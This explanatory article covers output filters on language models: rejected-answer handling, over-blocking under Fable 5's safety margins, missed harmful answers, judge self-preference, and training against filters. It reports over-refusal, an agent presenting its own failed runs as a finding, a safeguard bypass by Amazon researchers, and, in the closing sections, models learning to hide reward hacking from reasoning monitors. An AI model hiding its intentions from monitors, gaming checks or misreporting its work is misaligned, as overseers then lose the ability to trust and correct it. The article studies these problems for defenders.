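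Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. GPT-5's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The pair of test models mentioned earlier gives cleaner evidence, because they differed only in safety training, while GPT-5 and o3 differ in much more. In the test pair, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others. It also made safe answers to malicious prompts more helpful, by over one point on a four-point scale where a bare refusal scores 1.

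The one setback was on malicious prompts about illegal acts, where the model with the new training gave unsafe answers slightly more often than the one trained to refuse, though these answers were probably less serious. GPT-5's unsafe answers in biology were also less serious than o3's, with 14.7% carrying a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% for o3.

A prompt filter in front of such a generator blocks the safe partial answers along with the harmful ones. An answer filter can let the safe ones through if its policy distinguishes an overview from instructions. Other researchers keep the refusal but improve its content. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, adjusts the generator's activations as it writes so that a refusal includes an explanation and constructive alternatives.

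### What can replace a rejected answer

Once a filter has rejected an answer, the system can do several things, and each costs the user either time or content:

| Action | Extra delay | What the user may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed refusal | Almost none | The whole answer |
| New attempt | Another answer and check | Nothing if it passes, but it may fail for the same reason |
| Rewrite | Another answer and check | Specific details |
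| Deletion of a part | Little | The deleted passage and anything that depended on it |
| Weaker model | Another answer | Some quality |
| Human review | Minutes or more | Nothing, if the user can wait |

Retrying works best when many different answers would be acceptable, as in the story-writing experiment described earlier. For other requests, it often fails. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* warns developers that resending a blocked request to the same model usually brings another refusal. Developers also have to remove or rephrase the message that triggered the block, or the refusals will continue.

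Deletion suits problems confined to one passage. In the example of the cut, deleting the sentence about fat and muscle would satisfy a filter for gore and leave every instruction in place. Microsoft's filter can mark personal data in an answer as redacted, according to Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)*. The *Sensitive Content Stream Filter* for Drupal, a widely used website system, holds back the text between two markers, shows a replacement message and then resumes the answer. The tool works only if the markers are placed correctly.

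A weaker model can often answer safely because it lacks the knowledge or skill that makes the stronger one dangerous. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains how developers can set up Anthropic's service to send a blocked request to another model automatically. If that model is overloaded, the user gets the refusal. If the switch succeeds, later messages in the conversation usually go straight to the weaker model for about an hour, so one wrong block can affect several answers.

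Human review is practical for a newsletter that can wait an hour, but not for someone with a bleeding arm.

### Rewriting flagged answers

Hu and colleagues also tested rewriting flagged answers instead of blocking them. When the answer filter flagged an answer, two small probes on a language model's activations classified the request. One determined whether to rewrite the answer or refuse, and the other identified the subject. A small Qwen model then wrote a replacement, using instructions chosen based on both results. The same filter checked the replacement once, and if the replacement failed, the user got a fixed refusal.

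In the main test, this raised Usefulness from 85.7% to 95.0% and cut blocks from 9.6% to 0.24%. On ToxicChat, Usefulness rose from 92.6% to 96.0% and blocks fell from 4.1% to 0.5%. Harmful Exposure stayed at 2.40% in the main test and 0.62% on ToxicChat, because the filter had never flagged any of the harmful answers that users saw.

Hu and colleagues caution that equal Exposure in these tests does not prove that rewriting is as safe as blocking. People judged all 117 rewritten answers in the main test to be safe, but with a sample of that size, the true rate of harmful rewrites could still be as high as 2.5%.

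The gain in Usefulness is also less impressive than it sounds, since most of it came from refusals, which counted as useful because they mentioned the subject. Of the 120 flagged answers, the system sent only 37 for rewriting and replaced the other 83 with refusals tailored to the request. At least 80 of the 117 replacements that users saw were therefore refusals, and these account for at least 6.4 of the 9.4 points gained.

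Many of the originals were better than their replacements. When one user claimed that Hindus were unsuccessful because they lacked intelligence, the original answer explained why this was false. The filter flagged that answer, and the system replaced it with a short statement that the request broke the policy on stereotypes and a suggestion to look at evidence on education and economic opportunity. Both versions count as fully relevant. When another user asked for fetish dating apps, the rewrite referred to "alternative lifestyles" and kept the advice on privacy and meeting safely, but named no apps.

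In a review of 109 replacements, rewrites shortened answers from an average of 382 words to 248, and refusals shortened them from 326 to 61. Some replacements in conversations related to self-harm left out hotline numbers or other crisis-support information from the original answer. Hu and colleagues had no record of the number of such conversations, so they could not estimate how often this happened. An operator can reduce the risk with a fixed rule that adds the support information after every rewrite related to self-harm.

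The ToxicChat results show that the measure can reward vagueness. A version that always tried to rewrite and couldn't refuse openly produced 200 useful answers out of 230 flagged ones, compared with 194 for the main design. But another model classified 46% of that version's rewrites as disguised refusals, compared with 21% for the main design.

In the main test, 104 of the 120 flagged answers were harmless and relevant, so it may be better to check each flagged answer with a second scorer, show the original if it passes, and rewrite it only if it fails.

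The delay depends mostly on how the system classifies the request. With probes, classification and rewriting took 0.47 seconds on average, compared with 13.8 seconds when a language model did the classifying. Using GPT-5 as the rewriter took more than 17 seconds. These times exclude generating the original answer and running both filter checks, so the user would wait longer.

### What developers and users receive after a block

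An operator who rents a model usually gets a machine-readable record of a block, not a message for the user. Microsoft's *Content filtering*, a guide to its Azure service from 2024, and the documents from Anthropic and Google describe different records:

| Provider | Blocked prompt | Blocked answer |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | An error, with the message "The response was filtered" | A successful response marked "content_filter", usually with no text |
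| Google | A response with a block reason | A response marked "SAFETY", with the text removed |
| Anthropic | A successful response marked "refusal", often with a category and explanation | The same, sometimes after part of the answer has arrived |

The application has to turn this record into something a person can understand. If it prints only the answer, the user may see a blank space. Google's sample code prints the word "None".

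Blocks can also be hard to notice. A dashboard that counts only errors would miss all of Anthropic's refusals, because they arrive as successful responses. In the Azure service as Microsoft described it, however, if the filter was down or too slow, the answer went through unfiltered, with an error note in the record. An operator who needs every answer checked has to look for that note and withhold the answer.

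Developers may pay for text that nobody sees. Microsoft charges for blocked prompts and for the text of blocked answers. When Anthropic blocks a request before any output, it charges only in certain categories, such as biology, where it measures few false alarms. It charges in these categories to discourage large-scale attempts to get around the filter.

Products differ in what they show the user. In Anthropic's own apps, for example, when a request to Claude Fable 5 triggers the filter, the user usually gets a notice and an answer labelled with the name of a less capable model, as Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains.

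### Holding text back or withdrawing it

The more text the system holds back for checking, the longer the user waits for the first words. Suppose a generator writes 50 tokens a second and an answer has 400 tokens. If the system holds the whole answer, the user sees nothing for at least eight seconds. If it checks 50 tokens at a time, the first text can appear after about one second plus the time for the check.

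By default, Microsoft's service holds text back in this second way. It collects a chunk, checks it, and either releases it or stops the answer. Microsoft's *Content streaming* also describes an asynchronous mode, which shows each token at once and runs the filter in parallel. This removes the delay, but the warning may arrive up to about 1,000 characters (roughly 150 English words) after the forbidden content. The application then has to remove text that the user may already have read.

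Withdrawing an answer after a few seconds limits the copying if it reproduces song lyrics, but a user told to pull glass out of a wound may already have done it. Microsoft recommends the default mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries, and the asynchronous mode for uses such as internal development tools and creative writing. In 2024 it restricted the asynchronous mode to approved customers, but by 2026 it had made it available to all customers.

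Stopping an answer partway through also leaves a fragment, which Anthropic tells developers to treat as incomplete and discard. If they have set up a fallback model and are streaming, that model instead continues from the text already written. Without streaming, the service discards the fragment and the fallback model starts over.

Once the user has seen half of an answer, it is too late to rewrite it or draw another candidate. Hu and colleagues avoided this problem by checking complete answers and complete rewrites before showing them.

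### When the model acts before it answers

An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, for example to send emails or edit files. It may take many actions before it writes its final answer, and a filter on that answer cannot undo them. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a mailbox, and it deletes 200 important messages, then writes a polite summary. The filter approves the summary because it contains nothing harmful.

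The check therefore has to come before the action. Microsoft lets developers screen an agent at four points: the user's message, each proposed tool call, what the tool returns, and the final answer. Checks on tool calls run before the agent uses the tool, so they can stop an email from going out. Checks on what a tool returns can catch hidden instructions in a web page before the agent follows them. Microsoft still labels both tool checks as previews.

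Each check adds a delay, and an agent may make dozens of tool calls for one request. If each check takes half a second, checking 40 calls adds 20 seconds. An operator can reduce the delay by checking only actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments and deletions, and letting the agent read files without a check. But reading can do harm if the agent later shares what it read, so any tool that sends information out needs a check too.

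## When correct and harmless answers are blocked

An operator who finds a harmless answer among the blocked ones should first check it against the written policy. If the policy allows the answer, the scorer has made a mistake, and better training examples or a different threshold may fix it. But some operators block harmless content on purpose, because they would rather lose it than risk missing something dangerous. Retraining the scorer won't unblock that content unless the operator also decides to allow it.

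### Dangerous words in harmless sentences

Programmers "kill" a process when they force a program to stop. A correct answer to "How do I kill a Python process?" might tell the user to find the child processes, kill them, and then kill the parent. A filter that relies heavily on single words could easily reject this answer.

A guard classifier learns such associations from its training examples. Suppose that "kill" appears in 20% of the harmful examples and 1% of the harmless ones. The word then multiplies the odds that an answer is harmful by 20, so an answer that would otherwise score 0.05 scores 0.51, just over a threshold of 0.5. In a coding assistant, harmless answers may contain "kill" as often as harmful ones do, but the classifier still treats the word as evidence of harm.

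In fiction, history and medicine, the subject itself may be violent. A crime novel needs a murder, a history of the First World War has to mention poison gas, and correct advice about a deep cut has to mention the wound. Most policies forbid instructions and encouragement, not the subject itself. An account of how chlorine drifted across the trenches doesn't help anyone carry out an attack, but a method for producing the gas might. A scorer that detects only the subject will treat both alike. A novelist can often use a different sentence, and Redwood's violence filter relied on this, but a historian can't leave out the massacre that the user asked about.

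Answers that rebut abuse usually have to repeat some of it. In the rewriting experiment described earlier, the filter flagged an answer explaining why a user's claim about Hindus was false. Checking an answer while it is written probably makes this mistake more likely. If the answer starts with "Some people claim that this group is less intelligent", the filter processes the whole insult before the rebuttal begins. An operator could instruct the generator to start with "It is false that", so that the filter gets the context first.

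### Names of groups and dialects

The name of a minority can make a filter score harmless text as toxic, because abusive text often mentions minorities. Welbl and colleagues saw this with the word "gay" in their 2021 tests. They also tried removing text with high toxicity scores from a model's training data. This reduced the model's ability to predict text about marginalised groups, and text in their dialects, more than its ability to predict other text. When people reviewed output that still scored as toxic after strong filtering, they often disagreed with the score.

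Some of this bias comes from the people who label the training examples. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers were up to twice as likely to call tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Labellers who knew that a tweet was in this dialect were significantly less likely to mark it as offensive.

Those classifiers are old, and today's language models are much better at using context. The bias may be weaker now, but Mire and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models still often marked down African American English.

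An operator can test for bias against group names by swapping them. For example, the operator could write 500 harmless answers that each mention a religious group, with "Methodist" in one version and "Muslim" in the other. If the filter blocks 5 of the Methodist answers and 40 of the Muslim ones, the name must have caused the difference, because nothing else differs. Dialect is harder to test this way because it affects grammar as well as vocabulary, so people who speak the dialect have to write the second version.

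### XSTest and OR-Bench

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2024) created *XSTest*, the test set used in the earlier threshold comparison, to measure how often models refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous. Its 250 harmless prompts include figures of speech, definitions, historical events and words with two meanings. Another 200 prompts use similar wording but are harmful, so a model can't do well by answering everything. Meta's Llama 2, with its original instructions, refused 38% of the harmless prompts outright.

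*OR-Bench*, by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), is much larger, with about 80,000 harmless prompts that sound suspicious. Language models produced them by rewriting harmful requests, and other models checked that the results were harmless, so some may be debatable. About 1,000 are especially difficult. The test also has 600 toxic prompts, and models that rejected more of these generally rejected more harmless prompts too.

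Generators have improved since then. In the threshold comparison, the small Qwen model itself refused very few of XSTest's harmless prompts, and the filter caused nearly all the over-refusal.

Both tests are difficult on purpose, so their results don't measure how many ordinary requests a filter will block. Suppose a filter blocks 60% of prompts like the ones in these tests and almost nothing else. If one request in 200 sounds this dangerous, the filter wrongly blocks about 0.3% of traffic. In a product for crime writers or emergency doctors, it would wrongly block a far larger share.

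### OutGuard

Judging the answer instead of the request avoids many wrong blocks, as in the earlier comparison of prompt and answer filters. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) applies this idea in OutGuard, a filter for models that accept images as well as text.

To train OutGuard, they collected answers from two openly available models, LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5, and had five language models vote on which were harmful. Refusals and warnings counted as safe, even when the request was harmful. OutGuard then learned to separate safe answers from harmful ones using the generator's activations. A classifier for each layer combines them into

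**z = Σ aᵢ · hᵢ**

where hᵢ is the list of activations for token i and the weights aᵢ add up to 1. The classifier learns to give more weight to the tokens that matter most, since a harmful answer may contain many harmless words. It then converts z into a score. The classifiers that did well on held-out examples vote on each answer, and the majority decides. This takes about a fifth of a second on average.

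The closest competitor was an existing filter, LoD, which Li and Zhan retrained on the same examples and labels:

| | OutGuard on LLaVA | Retrained LoD on LLaVA | OutGuard on Qwen | Retrained LoD on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers missed, main test | 5.5% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| Harmless cases blocked, main test | 7.5% | 11.2% | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Harmful answers missed, unfamiliar data | 2.1% | 12.2% | 2.6% | 0.4% |
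| Harmless cases blocked, unfamiliar data | 20.8% | 27.9% | 25.6% | 43.8% |
| Harmless XSTest prompts blocked | 58.4% | 70.8% | 63.2% | 100% |

OutGuard blocked fewer harmless cases in every row. Li and Zhan write that it beat the retrained LoD on every measure in the main test, but on Qwen it missed more harmful answers, though apparently only about three more.

Much of the improvement probably came from the new examples and labels, not from OutGuard's design. In the main test on LLaVA, retraining cut the share of harmless cases that LoD wrongly blocked from 63% to 11%, but raised its miss rate from 0.3% to 9.5%. Some of the avoided mistakes also matter little to users, because blocking a refusal only replaces it with another refusal.

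The XSTest results are still poor. OutGuard had the lowest rate of wrong blocks among the filters tested, but it blocked 146 of the 250 harmless prompts on LLaVA and 158 on Qwen. Its training data may explain this. The ordinary examples were everyday questions about pictures, and the safe answers to dangerous-sounding requests were refusals and warnings. It would have learned little about requests that sound dangerous and deserve a full answer. (XSTest contains only text, so Li and Zhan generated a matching image for each prompt, and the results are not directly comparable with those of text-only filters.)

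### Blocking harmless content on purpose

A safety margin is a range of probably harmless content that a filter blocks on purpose. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives two reasons for having one. Classifiers sometimes underrate harmful requests, and blocking content that looks only slightly suspicious catches some of them. A margin also makes jailbreaks, which are ways of wording a request to get past the safeguards, less useful to attackers.

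Suppose harmful requests score at least 0.7, and an attacker finds wording that lowers any score by 0.3. A threshold of 0.5 would let through a harmful request whose score drops from 0.7 to 0.4, but a threshold of 0.2 would still block it. With the lower threshold, the attacker can get answers to requests that originally scored between 0.2 and 0.5, but these are probably harmless. Everyone else's requests in that range are blocked. A stronger attack could get past both thresholds.

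Anthropic used an unusually wide margin for Claude Fable 5, which it launched on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 is the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected organisations could use, but with stronger safeguards. Its classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). They checked users' requests as well as the model's output, so only some of their blocks were strictly part of the approval step. When they flagged something, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 usually answered instead.

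Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) says the company intentionally launched the model "with almost all biology queries blocked". A question about a blood test could therefore go to a weaker model even though nobody at Anthropic thought the question was dangerous.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic judged that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. It also argued that harmful and beneficial research can look alike. Making a live vaccine, for example, requires growing the pathogen that the vaccine protects against. Scientists developed captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Someone planning an attack can describe the work as ordinary research, so even a very good text classifier would struggle to tell the two apart.

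That argument supports blocking advanced research, but not questions about symptoms. Anthropic blocked those questions too because it did not yet have a classifier that could separate everyday biology from dangerous biology reliably enough. Waiting for one would have delayed the launch by weeks or months for everyone, including users with no interest in biology.

The rule from the section on thresholds helps explain the decision. Sending a request to a good but weaker model usually does less damage than refusing it, which justifies a lower threshold. Suppose that a harmful answer does 10,000 units of damage, refusing a harmless request does 10, and answering it with the weaker model does 1. The threshold should be about 0.001 if the system refuses and 0.0001 if it switches models. But the damage varies between users. A student may hardly notice the switch, while someone designing a drug may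 need the stronger model.

### What users lost

At launch, Anthropic reported that more than 95% of sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. The Hacker News (2026) pointed out that the remaining share includes justified blocks, so it is an upper limit on the disruption, not a false-positive rate.

The average also doesn't show who was affected. If 4% of sessions were about biology and the system switched models in all of them, 96% of sessions would go ahead normally, but a biologist would never get an answer from Fable 5. Tests by the company Vals AI found refusals on nearly 100% of questions about biology and cybersecurity.

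*Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, collects the results of several independent testers. Vals AI scored Fable 5 in two ways, once with Opus 4.8 answering the blocked questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers blocked questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
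| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |

On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 dropped from second place to 94th. The gap of almost 38 points comes from questions that the safeguards blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered correctly. These are exam questions that a widely available model could answer, so blocking Fable 5's answers probably prevented very little harm.

Both columns describe real products, because developers who rented the model had to set up the fallback themselves. For science questions, whether they did so mattered far more than the difference in ability between the two models. The overall index barely changed, presumably because few of its tasks triggered the classifiers.

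Switching models hurts performance more on difficult work. In Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where the safeguards brought in Opus 4.8. Differences between the tasks in the two groups may explain some of the gap.

Security professionals objected that the classifiers blocked defensive work. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the training organisation SANS Institute, told CSO that Fable 5 had sent routine tasks in incident response, detection and basic forensics to Opus 4.8. These were early tests by one user, but they fit the results from Vals AI. Testers also complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded a switch in a separate log entry instead of in the answer, so they had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured.

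In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the safeguards overeager and not especially precise, but noted that nobody had to use Fable 5, since Opus 4.8 remained available on the same terms as before. Even a biologist lost little from the launch compared with having only Opus 4.8, but lost a great deal compared with having a Fable 5 with accurate classifiers.

The model was not the main cause of these refusals. In the testing described in its system card, Anthropic found very low rates of over-refusal on prompts about its usage policy, user wellbeing and bias. Training the model to refuse less would therefore have done little to help someone with a biology question.

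### The classifier added in July

Three days after the launch, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic suspended both. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work from inside the safety margin. Less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, and restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

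The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. By Anthropic's account, then, many programmers lost access to useful answers so that the system could block something other models already offered. The classifier may still have had some security value, because a method that gets into the margin might be a first step towards a more serious attack. It also helped resolve a dispute that had made the model unavailable to everyone.

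### Fewer blocks since August

On 7 August, Anthropic announced a biology classifier that reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85% in its tests. The company had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, produced new training examples and retrained the classifier. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the other model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research.

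A fall in the number of blocks does not by itself show that the filter has become more accurate. Here are two invented updates that both reduce switches by 85%:

| | Before | After update A | After update B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests switched | 1,000 | 150 | 150 |
| Harmful requests among them | 30 | 30 | 20 |
| Harmless requests among them | 970 | 120 | 130 |

Update A still catches every harmful request that the old filter caught, while update B lets a third of them through. An operator who counted only switches could not tell the two updates apart. Anthropic checked whether the new classifier still catches harmful requests, and reports that it would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content. That rules out a collapse in detection, but the new classifier could still miss slightly more harmful requests than the old one.

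Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives in cybersecurity than before. It also describes the change as about 60% fewer interventions in an average Claude Code session, but this is a different measure because interventions include justified blocks. Part of the fall came from a new rule that lets the model look for software vulnerabilities but not write code that exploits them. If, for example, 40 of every 100 blocks had involved looking for vulnerabilities, the rule would have removed those 40 without making the classifier more accurate, and better accuracy would have had to remove only 20 more to reach 60%.

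The definition of a false positive also varies. In the system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic defines false positives as uses that "the classifier is not intended to block". A harmless request inside the safety margin may not count under that definition, because Anthropic intended to block it. The August announcement does count such requests. An operator comparing two filters needs to use one definition for both, and probably needs to report mistakes and deliberate blocks separately.

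Fable 5.1 still had a wide safety margin, and its safeguards were more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 is the same model with more permissive safeguards, so comparing the two gives an idea of how much the stricter safeguards lower performance. On the coding test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%, even though Opus 4.8 took over the cybersecurity tasks that Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked.

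The same arrangement continued when Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many questions about biology and cybersecurity still go to Opus models. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, a gap that could be due to chance. The tests differ, so these results don't show whether the safeguards' effect on performance shrank between the two versions.

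A better classifier cannot fully solve the problem of dual-use requests, because a defender and an attacker may ask for the same thing. Anthropic responds by checking who is asking. Its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos through verification programmes, which the company had recently expanded. This helps approved laboratories, but a student or independent researcher with the same harmless question may still get the weaker model.

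## When false or harmful answers are approved

A wrongly approved answer is harder to notice than a wrongly blocked one, because a user who gets a refusal may complain. The approved answer looks like any other, and the system records it as a pass. In the study for Microsoft and Goodfire, the answer filter missed 30 of 46 harmful answers, and the researchers could count them only because people had labelled every answer.

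When a filter approves a false or harmful answer, operators may make its threshold stricter. This works if the answer had a fairly high suspicion score. But if the score was 0.02, a threshold low enough to catch the answer would probably block many ordinary answers too. It's usually better to find out why the score was so low.

### No scorer checks for the mistake

Suppose a parent asks how much of a medicine to give a child who weighs 12 kg. The correct dose is 15 mg per kilogram, or 180 mg. The model's reply is friendly and grammatical, but an extra zero makes the recommended dose 1,800 mg.

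A harm filter could easily approve this answer, because it contains no threats, weapons or abuse. Neither Llama Guard's original six categories nor the four that Google's filter rates include false statements. A likeability scorer may not help either, since raters sometimes prefer an agreeable false answer to a correction. In the 2024 test of chatbots on emergency care, dangerous advice appeared in answers that had passed whatever safeguards those products had.

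The remedy is a separate correctness check, although it can block more correct answers than wrong ones. An operator can block fewer correct answers by checking only those that contain a dose, a legal deadline or another detail that could do serious damage if wrong. A program could catch the wrong dose above with one multiplication, but someone would have to supply the correct dose per kilogram and keep it up to date.

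### The answer is harmless but empty

An answer can pass every filter and still be useless. For example, a model might tell someone with a bleeding arm, "Every situation is different, so please speak to a professional." That reply is polite, grammatical and harmless, and it makes no claim that a fact-checker would dispute.

Strict filters make such answers a larger share of what users see, as happened to the vague advice about the deep cut.

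An operator can add a scorer that rates whether the user could act on the answer. This requires another check, and the scorer may reject an honest "I don't know" in favour of a guess. The system should therefore still allow "I don't know" when no informative candidate passes the correctness check.

For urgent and common questions, an expert can list what an answer must include. For a deep cut, the list might include telling the person to press on the wound and explaining when to call an ambulance. The system should approve an answer only if it includes every item on the list, instead of adding up points. Experts need time to write these lists, which cover only the questions that somebody foresaw.

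### The scorer sees only part of the task

An adult dose is wrong if the user mentioned ten messages earlier that the patient is a child. A scorer given only the answer cannot catch this mistake.

Agents make this problem worse because much of their work never appears in the final answer. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the research group Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their output limit too low, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A scorer that read only the write-up would see a clear claim supported by a figure, but it would also need the experiment's settings to catch the mistake.

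Checking a long task in pieces can fail in a similar way. For example, one part of a program may return a distance in metres while another expects feet. Each part could pass its own check, but the whole program would give wrong results.

The operator can give the scorer the whole conversation and, for an agent, a record of its settings and actions. This takes more computation, as it did with Anthropic's exchange classifier, and the amount grows with the length of the conversation. If a 300-token answer follows 6,000 tokens of conversation, the scorer has to process 21 times as much text as it would for the answer alone, unless it can reuse earlier computation.

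More context can also mislead a scorer, as with the early version of HaloGuard's streaming filter that judged answers mostly by their prompts.

### The language or subject is unfamiliar

A scorer that performs well on average can still perform badly on one subject. Iris Content Guard, for example, caught a much smaller share of requests about chemical weapons than of harmful requests in general. An agreement check would miss nearly all the false financial summaries in the study described earlier, but far fewer of the false answers to ambiguous questions.

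The same can happen with languages. Suppose nine in ten harmful answers are in English, and a filter catches 95% of those but only 60% of the rest. It catches 91.5% overall, but answers in other languages make up only a tenth of the harmful answers and 47% of the misses.

One remedy is to translate each answer into English before screening it. This adds a delay, and the scorer then rates a text that the user never sees. If the translation is fluent but wrong, the scorer may approve a harmful answer or block a harmless one. Slang, insults and technical terms are probably mistranslated most often.

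Labelled examples in each language avoid this problem but are expensive. With ten languages, 14 categories of harm and 100 examples for each combination, an operator needs 14,000 examples, about as many as Meta's experts labelled to train the original Llama Guard. Specialist subjects also need labellers who know the field. Until the examples exist, the operator can send answers in untested languages to human reviewers, but people who use those languages will wait longer.

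### The judge has the same blind spots as the generator

A judge model trained on much the same text as the generator can share its factual errors. It can also favour text because of who wrote it. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) defines self-preference as a model scoring its own output higher than text by people or other models, relative to human annotators' judgements. The comparison with people matters because the model's own answer may be better. If a judge picks its own answer in 70 of 100 pairs and people also pick that answer in 70, there is no sign of bias overall. If people pick it in only 50, the judge favours itself by 20 percentage points.

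The 2024 experiments suggest that models prefer their own text partly because they recognise it. The researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own text, and self-preference changed accordingly. They also swapped the labels that showed who had written each text, which reversed the preference for some models and datasets.

*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) discusses other explanations for why a model prefers its own output. The model may prefer whatever is most familiar, which includes its own writing. Or it may treat a certain style as good and so write in that style itself. If style is the cause, hiding the author's name won't remove the bias, and the judge may also favour other models that write the same way.

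The latest models still show this bias. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks and found that none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The models also preferred their own output to human work that was better by Epoch's standard, so differences in quality can't explain the preference. But these tasks come from a single organisation, so the result does not show how large the bias would be for everyday chatbot answers.

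The effect of a judge's bias toward the generator's answers depends on what the judge compares. In best-of-n, all the candidates usually come from the same generator, so an equal bonus for each would not change the ranking. With a fixed threshold, the bonus could get an inadequate answer approved. If the threshold is a quality score of 0.70 and an answer deserves 0.62, a bonus of 0.10 raises it to 0.72, and the system approves it. The bias could also lead a system to keep the generator's draft when a person has written a better one.

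Using a judge from another developer reduces the risk. The judge should also get the answer in a new conversation, without being told which model wrote it, because models can be more lenient about something they have just produced. A second developer means another bill and another company that receives users' text. Its judge may also make the same errors, since the panel of nine judges had only about two effective votes. For factual claims, checking against a source or a calculation is more independent, but someone has to find the source or write the program.

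### The generator has learned what passes

Some developers train the generator by rewarding answers that pass the filter. The generator can learn to stop writing bad answers, or to write the kinds of bad answers that the filter misses.

Suppose that 80% of a generator's answers are good, 18% are bad in ways the filter usually notices, and 2% are bad in ways it usually misses. The filter passes 95% of the good answers, 10% of the noticeable bad ones and 90% of the others. In each round of training, the generator learns to reproduce the mix of answers that passed:

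| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers written | 20% | 4.5% | 2.4% |
| Share of bad answers that the filter catches | 82% | 50% | 18% |
| Bad answers among those shown | 4.5% | 2.4% | 2.1% |

Users see fewer bad answers, so the training has helped. But the filter now catches fewer than one in five of the bad answers the generator still produces, and an operator who still assumes an 82% catch rate will greatly underestimate how many get through. In this example, training only changes how common each kind of answer is. Stronger training may also lead the generator to produce new kinds of bad answer that pass the filter.

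OpenAI researchers tested this kind of training on models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), one model read another's reasoning during programming tasks and looked for reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task properly. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than checking only actions and outputs, and the older GPT-4o could monitor the stronger o3-mini. When the researchers added the monitor's verdict to the training reward, a small amount of this training produced more capable and better-behaved models. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *The Most Forbidden Technique* that with stronger training, the models learned to hide their intentions in the reasoning.

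### Google's accidental penalty

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a similar result that Google got by accident. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared, fell by 61%. But features of the solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

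A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If shortcuts also rose by 26%, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46. This is a rough estimate, because the 26% refers to features of the solutions, not to confirmed shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty probably caused the drop. Google cites this case to explain why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

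The result applies only partly to filters on final answers. The model could stop mentioning a shortcut in its reasoning and still take it, because the reasoning only described the behaviour. In a final answer, the text is often the harm itself, so a generator that learns to leave out insults has stopped insulting people. False claims are more like the Google case, because a generator can learn to sound careful and well supported while its claims stay false. This happened when training on human ratings made wrong answers more convincing. A filter does not create this pressure if it only screens finished answers and its verdicts never influence the generator.

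### Keeping one check out of training

Mowshowitz's rule is to train on the final output and never on the method used to inspect the model. For an approval step, this means keeping at least one scorer out of training. Developers also shouldn't use that scorer to choose between versions of the generator, or keep rewriting the generator's instructions until the scorer stops flagging answers, because both have some of the same effect as training on its scores. The drawback is that developers can't use those scores to improve the generator, even when the scorer flags real faults.

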